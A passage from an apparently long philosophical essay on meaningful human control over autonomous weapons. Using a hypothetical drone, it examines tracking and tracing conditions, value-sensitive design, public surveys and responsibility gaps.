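Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded well to his near reasons. But it didn't respond to his more distant reason, which was to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no system for detecting that he wasn't ready to take over and slowing the car down. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always increase control, and that better automation sometimes can.

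At the barn, nobody had a near reason to attack that particular vehicle, because nobody knew it was there. The nearest reason was the commander's plan to destroy armour in the valley, and the designers' reasons and the law were more distant. People therefore controlled the attack only if distant reasons are enough for control. That is less plausible for the drone than for the car, because "spare civilians" doesn't settle what to do about a particular barn. A driver can work out such details on the road, but after the jamming the drone had only its software to do this.

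Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest a rule for conflicts. The system rules out any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then follows the nearest of those that remain. In one of their examples, John wants to drive past an accident, but his car takes over and pulls off the road so that he can help the victims, because the legal duty to help overrides his wish to go home.

This rule supports designers less than it may seem to. In the case of the refuelling crew, the law didn't protect the tank, so the commander's order conflicted only with the programmer's precaution, which doesn't have the authority of a law just because she wrote it earlier. The rule works only if engineers can tell a society's reasons from their own guesses about how to serve them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present it as one possible policy and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons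 a system should track.

### Four properties for developers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the two conditions into something developers could use. The team of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, including van den Hoven, brainstormed solutions, grouped them by theme and arrived at four properties. They illustrated these with automated cars and hiring software. The properties are a considered proposal that the team has not tested on a weapon, but they are easy to apply to the drone.

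One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to also specify where it ought to work, because a system can be used in ways it shouldn't be, just as a hammer can be used as a weapon. For the drone, the domain might be dry desert in daylight, with no civilians present. The programmer can use a map to keep the drone inside the desert, but restricting it to areas without civilians is much harder. The team accepts that moral boundaries will stay blurred and that people, not the software, must decide when to depart from them.

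People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A commander lacks such a representation if they take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of a tank when the true chance is one in twelve. The designers could reduce the risk of this mistake by showing the score differently or by training the commander.

A further property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. The drone's operator may have had the authority to stop an attack, but the jamming left them unable to do so. On this view, it would be wrong to blame the operator for failing to stop the attack on the vehicle by the barn.

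The remaining property links what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must be aware of their responsibility when they make it. After any outcome, investigators must also be able to readily identify the human decisions that led to it. For the drone, they would need a record of who set the threshold and why, and of what the labeller did about armoured ambulances.

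Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that such links may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. The links would change the results for two versions of the drone. If the design team had disbanded and left no records, that would be a serious problem even if the commander understood the drone perfectly. One conscientious programmer would no longer be enough if the officer who set the requirements had never thought about his own responsibility.

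The team thinks that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four is not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree. How much is enough depends on the context, and the team leaves that to case-by-case analysis.

### Whose reasons, and what kind

Veluwenkamp (2022), another Delft philosopher, argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" can mean either a motivating reason or a normative one. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they expect rain has a motivating reason, made up of a belief about the weather and a wish to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, they have no normative reason to take it, because no fact counts in favour of doing so. A commander may order an attack on what he believes are six tanks when they are really tractors with steel plates welded on. A drone that tracked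 his intention would bomb them, but one that tracked the normative reasons would not.

Veluwenkamp says that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrongly describe the reasons to be tracked as intentions and plans, and that Steven Umbrello, who has applied the account to weapons, makes the same mistake. Veluwenkamp thinks Fischer and Ravizza's theory makes sense only for normative reasons. A drug addict, for example, easily acts on her desires and beliefs, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

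This correction helps with the mistaken commander but creates a problem in another case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say that the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. If only normative reasons count, the weapon presumably fails the tracking condition. But she obviously controlled the attack, despite her bad reasons.

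Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can show who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If there is a reason to spare a family in a car, the programmer and the commander both have it, so the drone's response to it doesn't show which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp says defenders of the account could reject those moral theories, or they could return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for doing so. He prefers a third option, which is to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. A designer could still be responsible, but only because of what she understands. The drone's responsiveness to good reasons would not count as evidence that she was in control.

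### Control or good behaviour

Tracking may show only how well a system behaves, not who controls it. Nathan Wood (2026) argues that a system can be under someone's control without tracking their moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may become ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. He still controls the thermostat, and if he forgets to change it, he is at fault. He thinks the same would be true of a thermostat that learned how warm he felt and adjusted the room to suit him.

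Wood argues that people control a weapon through the limits and targeting parameters they set before launch. Under the right limits, he says, a weapon extends the will of the person who deploys it, even if nobody can guide or stop it afterwards. He assumes that everyone involved is trying in good faith to follow the law. Wood therefore agrees that people can exercise control in advance, but he focuses mainly on the person who deploys the weapon rather than its designer.

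Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat does track the reasons on which its owner acted, just as the unlawful weapon tracks its commander's. This would answer Wood, but it would make the tracking condition very easy to satisfy. Suppose a militia mines a road to kill anyone who drives along it. The mines respond to every reason the militia cares about, so they would satisfy the condition. That may be the right result, because the militia is in control in the sense that matters for blame, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never said that control makes a weapon acceptable. But a government that wanted to protect people on the road would need a different standard. The tracking condition provides one if the relevant reasons must include sparing civilians, but then Wood has a good case that this is a standard for good design and careful use.

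### How much is enough

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons sometimes don't single out one best action, which he thinks causes problems for both conditions. Suppose the drone finds a moderately important tank with one farmer nearby. Two careful people might disagree about whether to attack without either being mistaken. In that case no single response would count as the one that tracks the reasons, and the person who had to answer for the attack couldn't say that the reasons required it. A programmer who settled such cases in advance with a rule would be making her own choice, and to justify it she would need to show that she, and not the commander, was entitled to make it.

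Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the account less demanding by treating the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. This is reasonable for engineering, where a team may want to know which of two designs is better. But an army about to launch a drone needs to know whether control is good enough, and it could set that standard very low.

The tracing condition may be too low a standard, since an army might try to satisfy it by naming one engineer as the responsible person. Kozlovski says an arbitrary choice wouldn't work, because the responsible person needs the right training and the system must allow them to act on their responsibility. This rules out a programmer who has moved to another company and can't find out where the drone is flying.

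*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, December 2025) restates the tracing condition even more leniently. At least one person in a system's lifecycle must understand, or be "capable of understanding", its functions and potential effects, other people's reasonable moral responses, and their own role. The 2018 wording at least required someone to be in a position to understand the drone, whereas most competent engineers are capable of understanding it even if they have never seen its test results.

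Liu and Xu are much stricter elsewhere in the same chapter. They say that in high-risk operations, including deploying autonomous weapons, AI must only support people, who make the final decision. If they mean the decision to launch, the commander in the valley example made it, but if they mean the decision to attack, nobody did, however well the programmer understood the drone.

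## Value-sensitive design of weapons and its critics

If a weapon has to respond to the right human reasons, someone must decide what those reasons are and how the weapon should respond to each. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing this. Designers find out what matters to the people a technology affects and turn the answers into design requirements. Several writers who build on the Delft account recommend it for autonomous weapons. It could strengthen the case for treating design as control, because it gives designers an orderly way to settle moral questions before anyone launches the weapon. But it also makes it easier to see how many of those questions designers have to settle by guessing.

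### Three investigations

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s, originally for computer systems. They use "value" to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy or safety. A design team carries out three kinds of investigation and moves back and forth between them, since a discovery in one can change the others.

In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. Direct stakeholders, such as the drone's operator, use the technology. Indirect stakeholders, such as a farmer who drives through the valley, are affected by it without using it. The team also has to specify whose safety it means. Some pistols have a safety catch built into the trigger, which protects the owner and bystanders from accidental shots. The catch also lets the owner fire faster, which increases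 the danger to the person the gun is aimed at.

The empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to find out how stakeholders understand these values and which they would give up for others. Values can also conflict with convenience. Friedman and her colleagues give the example of a web browser that asks permission for every cookie, which respects the user's consent but is too annoying to use. A drone that asked its operator about every object in the valley might also be too annoying to use, and the operator might start approving requests without looking.

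In the technical investigation, the team studies how particular features help or hinder the values, and designs better features. For example, electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not hear them coming, so governments now require carmakers to add an artificial sound. A design team that asked only its customers might never have thought of this danger, because the pedestrians at risk aren't the ones buying or driving the car.

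### From protecting civilians to a number

Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy, a tool for translating values into design features. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what the technology must do or be like, and it has to be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement is more specific about when the norm applies, what the technology should achieve and how. The lower levels don't follow logically from the higher ones, so someone has to make a judgement at each step.

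Suppose the drone's designers start with the protection of civilians. They adopt two norms: the drone must attack only enemy armoured vehicles, and it must hold fire when its bomb could hurt civilians nearby. They then write three requirements.

| Requirement | How the tester checks it | What someone could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Target class: tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but not ambulances or wrecks | Runs the classifier on correctly labelled pictures of each type | Whether a tank still belongs in the class when its crew is climbing out |
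| Threshold: the software flags at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000, in each kind of weather and for each common make | Shows it about 3,000 civilian vehicles per condition and expects no false alarms | Why one in 1,000 is acceptable, and which makes and weather go on the list |
| Abort: the drone holds fire if it detects a person within 50 metres or its map shows a building within 200 metres, and checks again just before release | Stages trials with dummies and compares the map with the ground | How close is too close, and how many tanks the army should let escape |

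The designers' first disputable choice was to put civilians at the top of the hierarchy. A surrendering tank crew are not civilians, so nothing in the hierarchy is meant to protect them, although the rule about people within 50 metres might do so by accident. The army also values the lives of its own soldiers, and a tank that escapes may kill some of them the next day.

The choice of norms matters even more. If the designers had adopted only the first norm, the drone could have passed every test and still bombed the tank by the barn. The law requires proportionality, but the designers couldn't have written a test for that norm because they don't know how much destroying a particular tank will matter. Their second norm uses distances instead, so it is stricter than the law when the barn is empty and may be too lax when a tank full of ammunition stands 250 metres from a school.

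The requirements involve further choices. The rule about people wouldn't have protected anyone inside the barn, because an infrared camera can't see through its walls. The rule about buildings would have, but it also puts land off limits. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.126 square kilometres, so if the valley has 400 buildings whose circles don't overlap, the rule excludes about 50 of its 100 square kilometres. With a radius of 100 metres, it would exclude only about 13. The enemy would also soon learn to park beside barns, which might expose the farmers to other weapons. The programmer can't determine by calculation whether the protection outweighs these drawbacks.

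A written hierarchy at least shows other people where these choices are. Van de Poel thinks a democratic society should be able to see and dispute them, though he doesn't claim that transparent choices are always better. The hierarchy would also give investigators a record of who chose 200 metres and why, which is the kind of record Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want.

A design can also meet a requirement without serving the norm behind it. In her own example, Verdiesen starts with accountability and derives the norms of transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm. These lead to features such as a display of the weapon's decision tree and a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form. But the drone's classifier consists of many adjustable numbers, and a screen could show all of them without explaining why the drone mistook a tractor for a tank. Verdiesen uses the hierarchy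 only for orientation, which seems wise.

### Umbrello's two levels

Steven Umbrello makes the most ambitious claim for design. He argues that a "fully" autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control if people exercise that control at two levels, which he calls operational and design.

The operational level is military planning. Umbrello uses Ekelhof's example of the F-16 pilot who can't see a target that other people reviewed before the flight. He concludes that it is a mistake to look for control only in the relationship between a weapon and its operator. Plans limit what any soldier or weapon may do, so neither is fully autonomous in the sense that worries people.

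Umbrello adopts the tracking and tracing conditions at the design level. He thinks planners can't sensibly choose a weapon they don't understand, and engineers can't build a suitable one without knowing the planners' aims and legal limits. He therefore wants operational planners to join the design team. If planning and design are both done properly, he says, full autonomy is not a problem, and greater autonomy may even increase control by making the weapon more responsive to people's reasons. He says he isn't advocating the development of such weapons.

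He applies the idea to a case in which a weapon kills a civilian. If the death falls within the harm that planners lawfully accepted beforehand, investigators can trace it to the briefing. If the weapon kills far more people than the planners accepted, investigators should examine how its makers designed it and whether it responded properly to the planners' intentions.

The attack by the barn doesn't fit either description. Nobody had estimated the harm, so investigators would have no accepted figure to compare with the result. Umbrello admits that changing situations are harder than preplanned attacks, and that planning may not provide enough control in them. But he associates this difficulty mainly with ground weapons, and regards replacing a pilot as fairly harmless. The drone over the valley has the same difficulty as a ground robot if nobody has examined the target beforehand.

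His argument also relies too heavily on limits, which remove options without selecting among the rest, as Hughes's layers do. The proposal is still good advice on how to organise a project, since a planner who had worked with the programmer might have asked how the drone would treat barns.

### Boshuijzen-van Burken's case for asking the public

In 2023 Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, a researcher at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, set out how value-sensitive design might apply to autonomous weapons. She objects to the idea that a weapon is morally neutral until someone programs the laws of war into it. Engineers also build values into the choice of sensors, the balance between false alarms and missed targets, and the size of the battery.

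Boshuijzen-van Burken thinks the designers should consult society as well as the armed forces. Umbrello suggested in earlier work that they should mainly include the values of military stakeholders, and that this might make the weapons more acceptable to society. Boshuijzen-van Burken reasonably doubts that it would. She also appeals to the Martens clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. If the public's conscience has legal weight, designers have a reason to find out what it is.

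Her proposal is more modest than Umbrello's, because she presents the method as a way to design better weapons and doesn't argue that it would put them under human control. She acknowledges that she found no published account in her literature review of anyone taking an autonomous system through all three investigations. Much of the technology is secret, and campaigners and soldiers may be reluctant to work together. Military procurement can take so long that the people who did the conceptual work have moved to other jobs by the time the engineers need them again.

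### Verdiesen's alternative to control

Verdiesen, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Delft with the Dutch army's support, used value-sensitive design to structure her research but concluded that meaningful human control was not enough. One of her reasons is that engineers and soldiers normally understand control as the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. She defines an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch, so nobody can control it in that sense. She proposes human oversight, in which institutions supervise the weapon's use and can hold people accountable.

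Her framework covers the time before, during and after use, and distinguishes the technology, the people working with it and the institutions above them. Before a drone flight, people turn values into norms and then into observable requirements. During the flight, monitors check the drone's inputs and actions against those requirements, without having to understand its internal workings. Afterwards, a review body can demand explanations and change the requirements for the next flight. She tested the framework with a computer model of how an army would plan and later evaluate a drone flight.

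She also simplified the method. She skipped the full stakeholder analysis and concentrated on the obvious groups, namely the military, policymakers, industry and NGOs. She took the values from her own earlier research, and she didn't design a weapon because that would have been too large a project for a thesis.

Even if the brigade had adopted her framework, the jamming would have prevented anyone from monitoring the drone during the attack. If the drone had returned with its records intact, reviewers could have learned that it had bombed a vehicle beside a barn, found that it had no rule about buildings, and demanded one before the next flight. Such a review would be a real improvement, but it would come too late to protect anyone who had been in the barn.

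Verdiesen's argument against relying on control is less persuasive, because people can control some things without intervening in them, such as a thermostat that runs all night. She sometimes describes oversight as a replacement for meaningful human control and sometimes as a complement to it. "Complement" is the better description, because a review body can punish people for careless decisions but can't make those decisions for them. Her framework also gives little support to the claim that designers control attacks, since she proposed it partly because she thought nobody could control them.

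### What the surveys asked

Design teams can draw on a few surveys of people's values. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) compared attitudes to autonomous weapons with attitudes to human-operated drones. They surveyed military personnel from the Dutch Ministry of Defence and, separately, civilians, but neither sample was representative. Participants read about a vehicle speeding towards a supply convoy in a conflict area, and the researchers randomised the order of the scenarios and questions. The questions covered trust, blame, harm, dignity, fairness, anxiety and three other items.

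Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it showed less respect for the dignity of human life. Verdiesen adds that respondents from the ministry also had less trust and confidence in it and supported it less. A designer can learn from these answers that people are uneasy, but not what to do about it, because an anxious person might want a better camera, a human who approves each attack or no such weapon at all. Boshuijzen-van Burken also points out that the scenario wasn't neutral. A speeding vehicle may remind soldiers who have served abroad of real danger that most Dutch civilians have never experienced.

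Verdiesen and Virginia Dignum later brought together 14 experts from defence, policy, research, industry and an NGO, and obtained usable results from 12. The experts considered a drone protecting soldiers who were clearing roadside bombs. The drone detected people behind a rock aiming weapons at the soldiers, and could warn the soldiers, ask permission to attack or attack automatically. The experts ranked the options, discussed the values involved, and ranked them again. The discussion changed how acceptable they found some options, and trust in the drone's decision-making emerged as crucial. Twelve experts can't show what the public would think, but the changes suggest that a survey may record opinions that people would change after an hour's discussion.

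The largest study gave people a limited budget to spend on a weapon's features, so they had to choose between values, whereas surveys usually let respondents call everything important. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe how they prepared the study. They interviewed seven people, then held a two-hour online session in which 17 participants, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists, typed their ideas anonymously. The group named 51 values. The researchers chose two of the examples the group had discussed, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs.

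Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians took the survey. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender and education, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. Asked directly, 54% supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33% did not.

The submarine could detonate a mine by itself if it was 99% sure it had found one. Respondents increased human control less often than any other value. About 31% added no human control, 61% wanted the submarine to ask permission when it was less than 99% sure, and 7% wanted it to ask every time. For the drone, 40% chose video recordings of the bombings, 39% an emergency communication system, 32% extra battery power and 28% human-assisted decision-making.

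The last figure doesn't show that 72% of Australians don't want a human involved, because the budget covered only about a quarter of the features. The published shares imply that people chose slightly fewer than two of the seven on average. If they had chosen at random, each feature would have received about 27%. Human-assisted decision-making was therefore about as popular as the average feature, although the comparison is rough because the features had different prices.

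The written explanations also suggest that some people chose the communication system because their phones fail during bushfires, which has little to do with controlling a weapon. The researchers included video recordings mainly to represent accountability, but many people wanted them to settle disputes about the facts or to improve the drone. A designer who counted every vote for video recordings as a vote for accountability would have misunderstood these people.

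The researchers also told respondents that the drone had struck the intended target in 98% of cases. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank can still hit the tractor precisely, so this figure doesn't show that 98% of the targets were lawful. Few respondents could be expected to notice this, so their willingness to do without human control may partly reflect how the researchers described the drone's accuracy.

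In their explanations, people often said that control mattered more for the drone because it would carry bombs over places where people live, and less for a submarine deep under water. Of those who added no human control to the submarine, 23% added it to the drone. The two tasks differed in too many other ways to prove that the risk to people caused this difference, but the comments support that reading. They also suggest that designers should ask about a particular weapon in a particular place instead of asking whether people like autonomy.

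Opinions also vary between countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Respondents in China were more supportive overall, but people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

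Designers can use any such result only if they know why people object. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, separates opposition in principle from opposition that depends on how well the weapons work. A better classifier may persuade someone who fears mistakes, but not someone who thinks using these weapons is morally unacceptable. One of the study's statements is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions "without human control". Two people could agree with it and still disagree about the drone over the valley because only one of them counts the programmer's work as human control, and no survey can settle for the designers whether that work does count.

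### No rule for ranking values

Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory for ranking values. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren similarly argue that without explicit ethical commitments, a team can't tell genuine moral values from preferences. The team might then follow the majority and seriously harm a minority.

In the Australian survey, people designing the submarine raised national self-sufficiency to a high level more often than any other value, which meant using more parts from Australia and its allies. They had sensible reasons, such as jobs and secure supplies. But if buying those parts left less money for a sensor that spots divers, their popularity wouldn't make the choice right.

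Defenders can reply that a team may add whatever ethical theory it thinks best, and Jacobs and Huldtgren themselves want teams to state their commitments openly. Weapons designers also have more guidance than most designers. Verdiesen notes that countries with very different histories have formally endorsed human rights and the protection of civilians. A public vote could not entitle an army to attack tractors. But the law doesn't specify whether the software may flag one civilian vehicle in 1,000 or one in 5,000, and the drone's designers face questions of that sort.

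This objection is mainly about the ethics of the weapon. Designers who cared more about destroying tanks than about farmers' lives could turn that ranking into equally precise requirements. Their drone would be morally worse, but they would have just as much control over it.

### The people under the drone

The people most likely to be attacked rarely have any say in how weapons are designed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list citizens of hostile nations among the stakeholders, and their method of selecting participants gives priority to people affected by a technology. But they excluded everyone outside Australia and serving members of the Australian armed forces, because getting ethics approval to include them would have taken longer than the funding allowed. They acknowledge this as a limitation and recommend including both groups in future.

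An army can't consult enemy soldiers about the design of a secret weapon. One could also argue that the law already represents these people's interests, since their governments helped write it and it protects civilians on every side.

But the programmer can't learn from the law where families in the valley take shelter, or that farmers there have started welding steel plates to their tractors. Refugees and aid workers from similar wars could tell her a good deal about both without being shown anything secret. SIPRI notes that people surrender in different ways, which outsiders may also know and engineers may not.

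The objection is partly about fairness, because people shouldn't bear a deadly risk without anyone listening to them. It is also about control, because a programmer can't write a rule to protect people sheltering in barns if nobody has told her that they shelter there.

### Making the weapon respectable

Another worry, which has some basis, is that the method legitimizes weapons that nobody should build. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that aligning the systems with people's values should make them more ethical and also increase support for their military use. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre. Respondents could turn down every feature, but "do not build this drone" wasn't an option. The third of respondents who opposed autonomous weapons therefore spent the exercise improving two military systems, and an army could easily present their choices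 as consent.

Supporters of the method might answer that a good conceptual investigation can end in a decision not to build the weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken herself thinks ethicists and designers should first discuss why anyone would want it. Supporters could also say that if an army will build the drone anyway, people in the valley are better off with a rule about barns.

The second answer is strong when the decision to build really is final, but designers often have an interest in believing that it is. The first answer means little unless someone on the team has the authority to stop the project. Otherwise, the team can only choose between versions of the weapon, whatever it learns about the value of human life.

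None of this affects whether people control the drone. They could have excellent control over a weapon that was wrong to build, and someone who opposes autonomous killing in principle may care little how carefully the drone's designers chose the abort distance.

### Moral questions as engineering problems

Elke Schwarz doubts that programmers can fully direct what their machines do. She also worries that engineering habits narrow moral judgement. Engineers are good at solving problems they can state precisely. When they meet a moral question, they may replace it with one they can solve and then forget they have done so.

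The value hierarchy encourages this replacement. The designers began by asking how to protect civilians and ended by asking whether a building stood within 200 metres. After a year of testing that distance, they may come to assume that a drone that keeps to it protects civilians. Designers also tend to drop considerations that nobody can measure, such as mercy towards a beaten enemy, as they turn values into requirements. Verdiesen reports a similar warning from Peter Kroes and van de Poel, who think that nobody can measure values objectively because deciding how to measure them requires value judgements.

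The best reply is that people need precise rules whenever they build something dangerous. A bridge engineer also turns the value of human life into a permitted load, and we wouldn't want her to omit the number because it seemed cold. The hierarchy may even protect moral judgement by recording which question the number replaced, so a colleague can later ask whether 200 metres still makes sense.

But the bridge engineer can describe the risk quite fully in advance, while proportionality depends on circumstances that keep changing. Schwarz's worry therefore concerns control as well as ethics. If the commander also comes to believe the abort rule protects civilians, he may not ask who is living in the valley before he launches the drone, although only he can find out.

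### Values after delivery

Even a well-chosen requirement may be weakened once the weapon is in use. Verdiesen points out that the same value can require different features in different places. A drone for remote military areas and a formation of 300 drones over a football stadium both need to be safe, but the formation needs much stricter rules about keeping its distance. If the army moved the valley drone to a town, the 200-metre rule would stop it from attacking almost anywhere. The commander would then be under pressure to have someone reduce the distance, perhaps without repeating the discussion that produced it.

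Verdiesen describes a more general form of this difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, engineers can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive or impossible.

Friedman's method addresses this problem in principle, because its investigations are supposed to continue as the team learns more. Verdiesen's review after each flight serves the same purpose. This may work for software, which a programmer can update in an afternoon once she knows what went wrong. It works less well when the drones fail to return, the records are secret, or the people who understood the original choice have left.

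The designers could also lock the threshold and the abort distance so that nobody in the field could change them. This would stop a commander who wanted more targets, such as the superiors in the +972 account of Lavender, from overriding the designers' values. But it would also stop a careful commander from raising the threshold after dust had started to cause false alarms. Locking the settings would replace the commander's judgement with the designers' guess about a war that they haven't seen.

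## Whether responsibility is shared or lost among many people

When designers and commanders can both change a drone's settings, each side can blame the other for an attack that goes wrong. Critics of the idea that design is control see this as a general problem, because dozens of people help to make an autonomous weapon. Each makes a small choice, knows little about where an army will use the weapon, and could not alone have prevented a particular death. If those choices count as human control over an attack, everyone who had control also has an excuse, and nobody has to answer for the deaths. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that no single actor can definitively bear the responsibility, because developers, operators and the machine each make some of the decisions.

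The argument that responsibility is lost among many people can mean that nobody is responsible, that many people are each slightly responsible, or that the wrong person takes the blame. These are different problems. A better investigation might help if the wrong person is taking the blame, but not if nobody is responsible.

### An excavator at the edge of a town

Suppose another army orders the drone from the valley. Before delivery, the manufacturer retrains the classifier on new pictures, 600 of which show excavators. Under the labelling guide, any vehicle with tracks counts as armoured, so three labellers each mark 200 of the excavator pictures as showing armoured vehicles. Mistakes by any two of them would have been enough for the classifier to learn the error.

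The customer then complains that the drone misses too many camouflaged tanks, and its procurement officer asks for a lower threshold. The programmer lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 and warns in the release notes that false alarms will increase. Two years later, a commander sends a drone to the edge of a town that was shelled the night before. The software gives an excavator clearing rubble a score of 0.8. The drone bombs it, killing the driver and two rescue workers.

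The excavator would have scored far below 0.7 with correct labels, and a score of 0.8 would not have led to an attack under the old threshold. Real cases may well be similar. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) predicts that errors by autonomous weapons will usually come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, and argues that accountability should cover the whole system.

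### Sparrow's case that nobody is responsible

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Andreas Matthias in 2004. As John Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), people normally trace a machine's failure to its designers, or sometimes its owners, because they control how it operates. Matthias thought this no longer worked for machines that learn their behaviour from experience, and that societies would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of what they did.

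The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says we owe this to our enemies, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

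He thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If they told the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

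Sparrow considers the commander next. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may miss, and Sparrow thinks existing autonomous weapons are similar enough that the officer is responsible for them too. But he argues that if a weapon really chose its own targets, blaming the officer for its choices would be unfair. Nor could anyone punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Using such a weapon would therefore be unfair either to its victims or to the officer who took the blame.

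The more an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on what it has learned for itself, the less control its programmers have and the less fair it is to blame them. This is a problem for the view that programmers control such weapons. If the weapon's behaviour does follow from their decisions, they have more control, but Sparrow's main reason for excusing them no longer applies.

The programmer in the excavator case can't use that excuse, because the classifier stayed the same after delivery. Her warning only partly protects her from blame. She told the customer that false alarms would increase, and the customer accepted this, but she didn't say that the drone would attack excavators, because she didn't know. Whether she is to blame for not knowing depends on whether a careful programmer would have tested the drone on construction machinery.

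*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* asks readers to imagine a purer case, in which everyone involved does what they reasonably can to foresee failures and the weapon still carries out an indiscriminate attack. This will probably happen eventually. But people also die in accidents with carefully built bridges and carefully tested drugs, and we don't usually conclude that nobody should make either.

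### Deaths within a permitted rate of failure

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to answer Sparrow. They begin with his own analogy between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, who can make choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. They point out that it is clear who is responsible when child soldiers kill. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and his adult lieutenants were responsible because they armed children and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely. The same goes for people who deploy a weapon that isn't competent to do its job.

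For less autonomous machines, they use the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Suppose a bridge must carry vehicles of up to five tonnes for a hundred years. If it collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and so, probably, is the inspector who approved it. If it collapses because a driver takes a seven-tonne lorry across, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses after heavy rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed for other things.

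For weapons, this gives each group its own duty. Public authorities must set the tolerance level and license only weapons that meet it. Engineers must build to that level, and commanders must stay within the conditions it assumes. If the permitted rate were one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants, and everyone had done their duty, nobody would be to blame for that non-combatant's death. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault, but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

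Their two conditions are that the weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as technically feasible. They compare civilians facing such a weapon to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might collapse and drown the villagers, but they are still better off if floods would otherwise have been more likely to kill them.

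The customer's request in the excavator case is suspect on this account because the army, which wanted more destroyed tanks, decided for itself how many mistakes to tolerate. A public authority was supposed to make that decision. If the lower threshold made the drone more dangerous to civilians than ordinary soldiers would have been, the army should not have used it.

The labels show why the second condition matters. Excavators are rare, so the drone could flag nearly all of them and still keep its overall false alarm rate within the permitted limit. An investigator who looked only at that rate would call the three deaths a tolerated failure. But correcting one line in a labelling guide was feasible, so the risk was not as low as it could have been, and someone at the manufacturer was at fault.

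Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame. A company that sells a malaria drug may owe compensation to the rare patient who hallucinates, even if it was right to sell the drug. Families of people killed in war can rarely expect similar compensation, so a death that nobody is to blame for often goes uncompensated. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product but a victim has "no real legal recourse".

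### Many people, each a little

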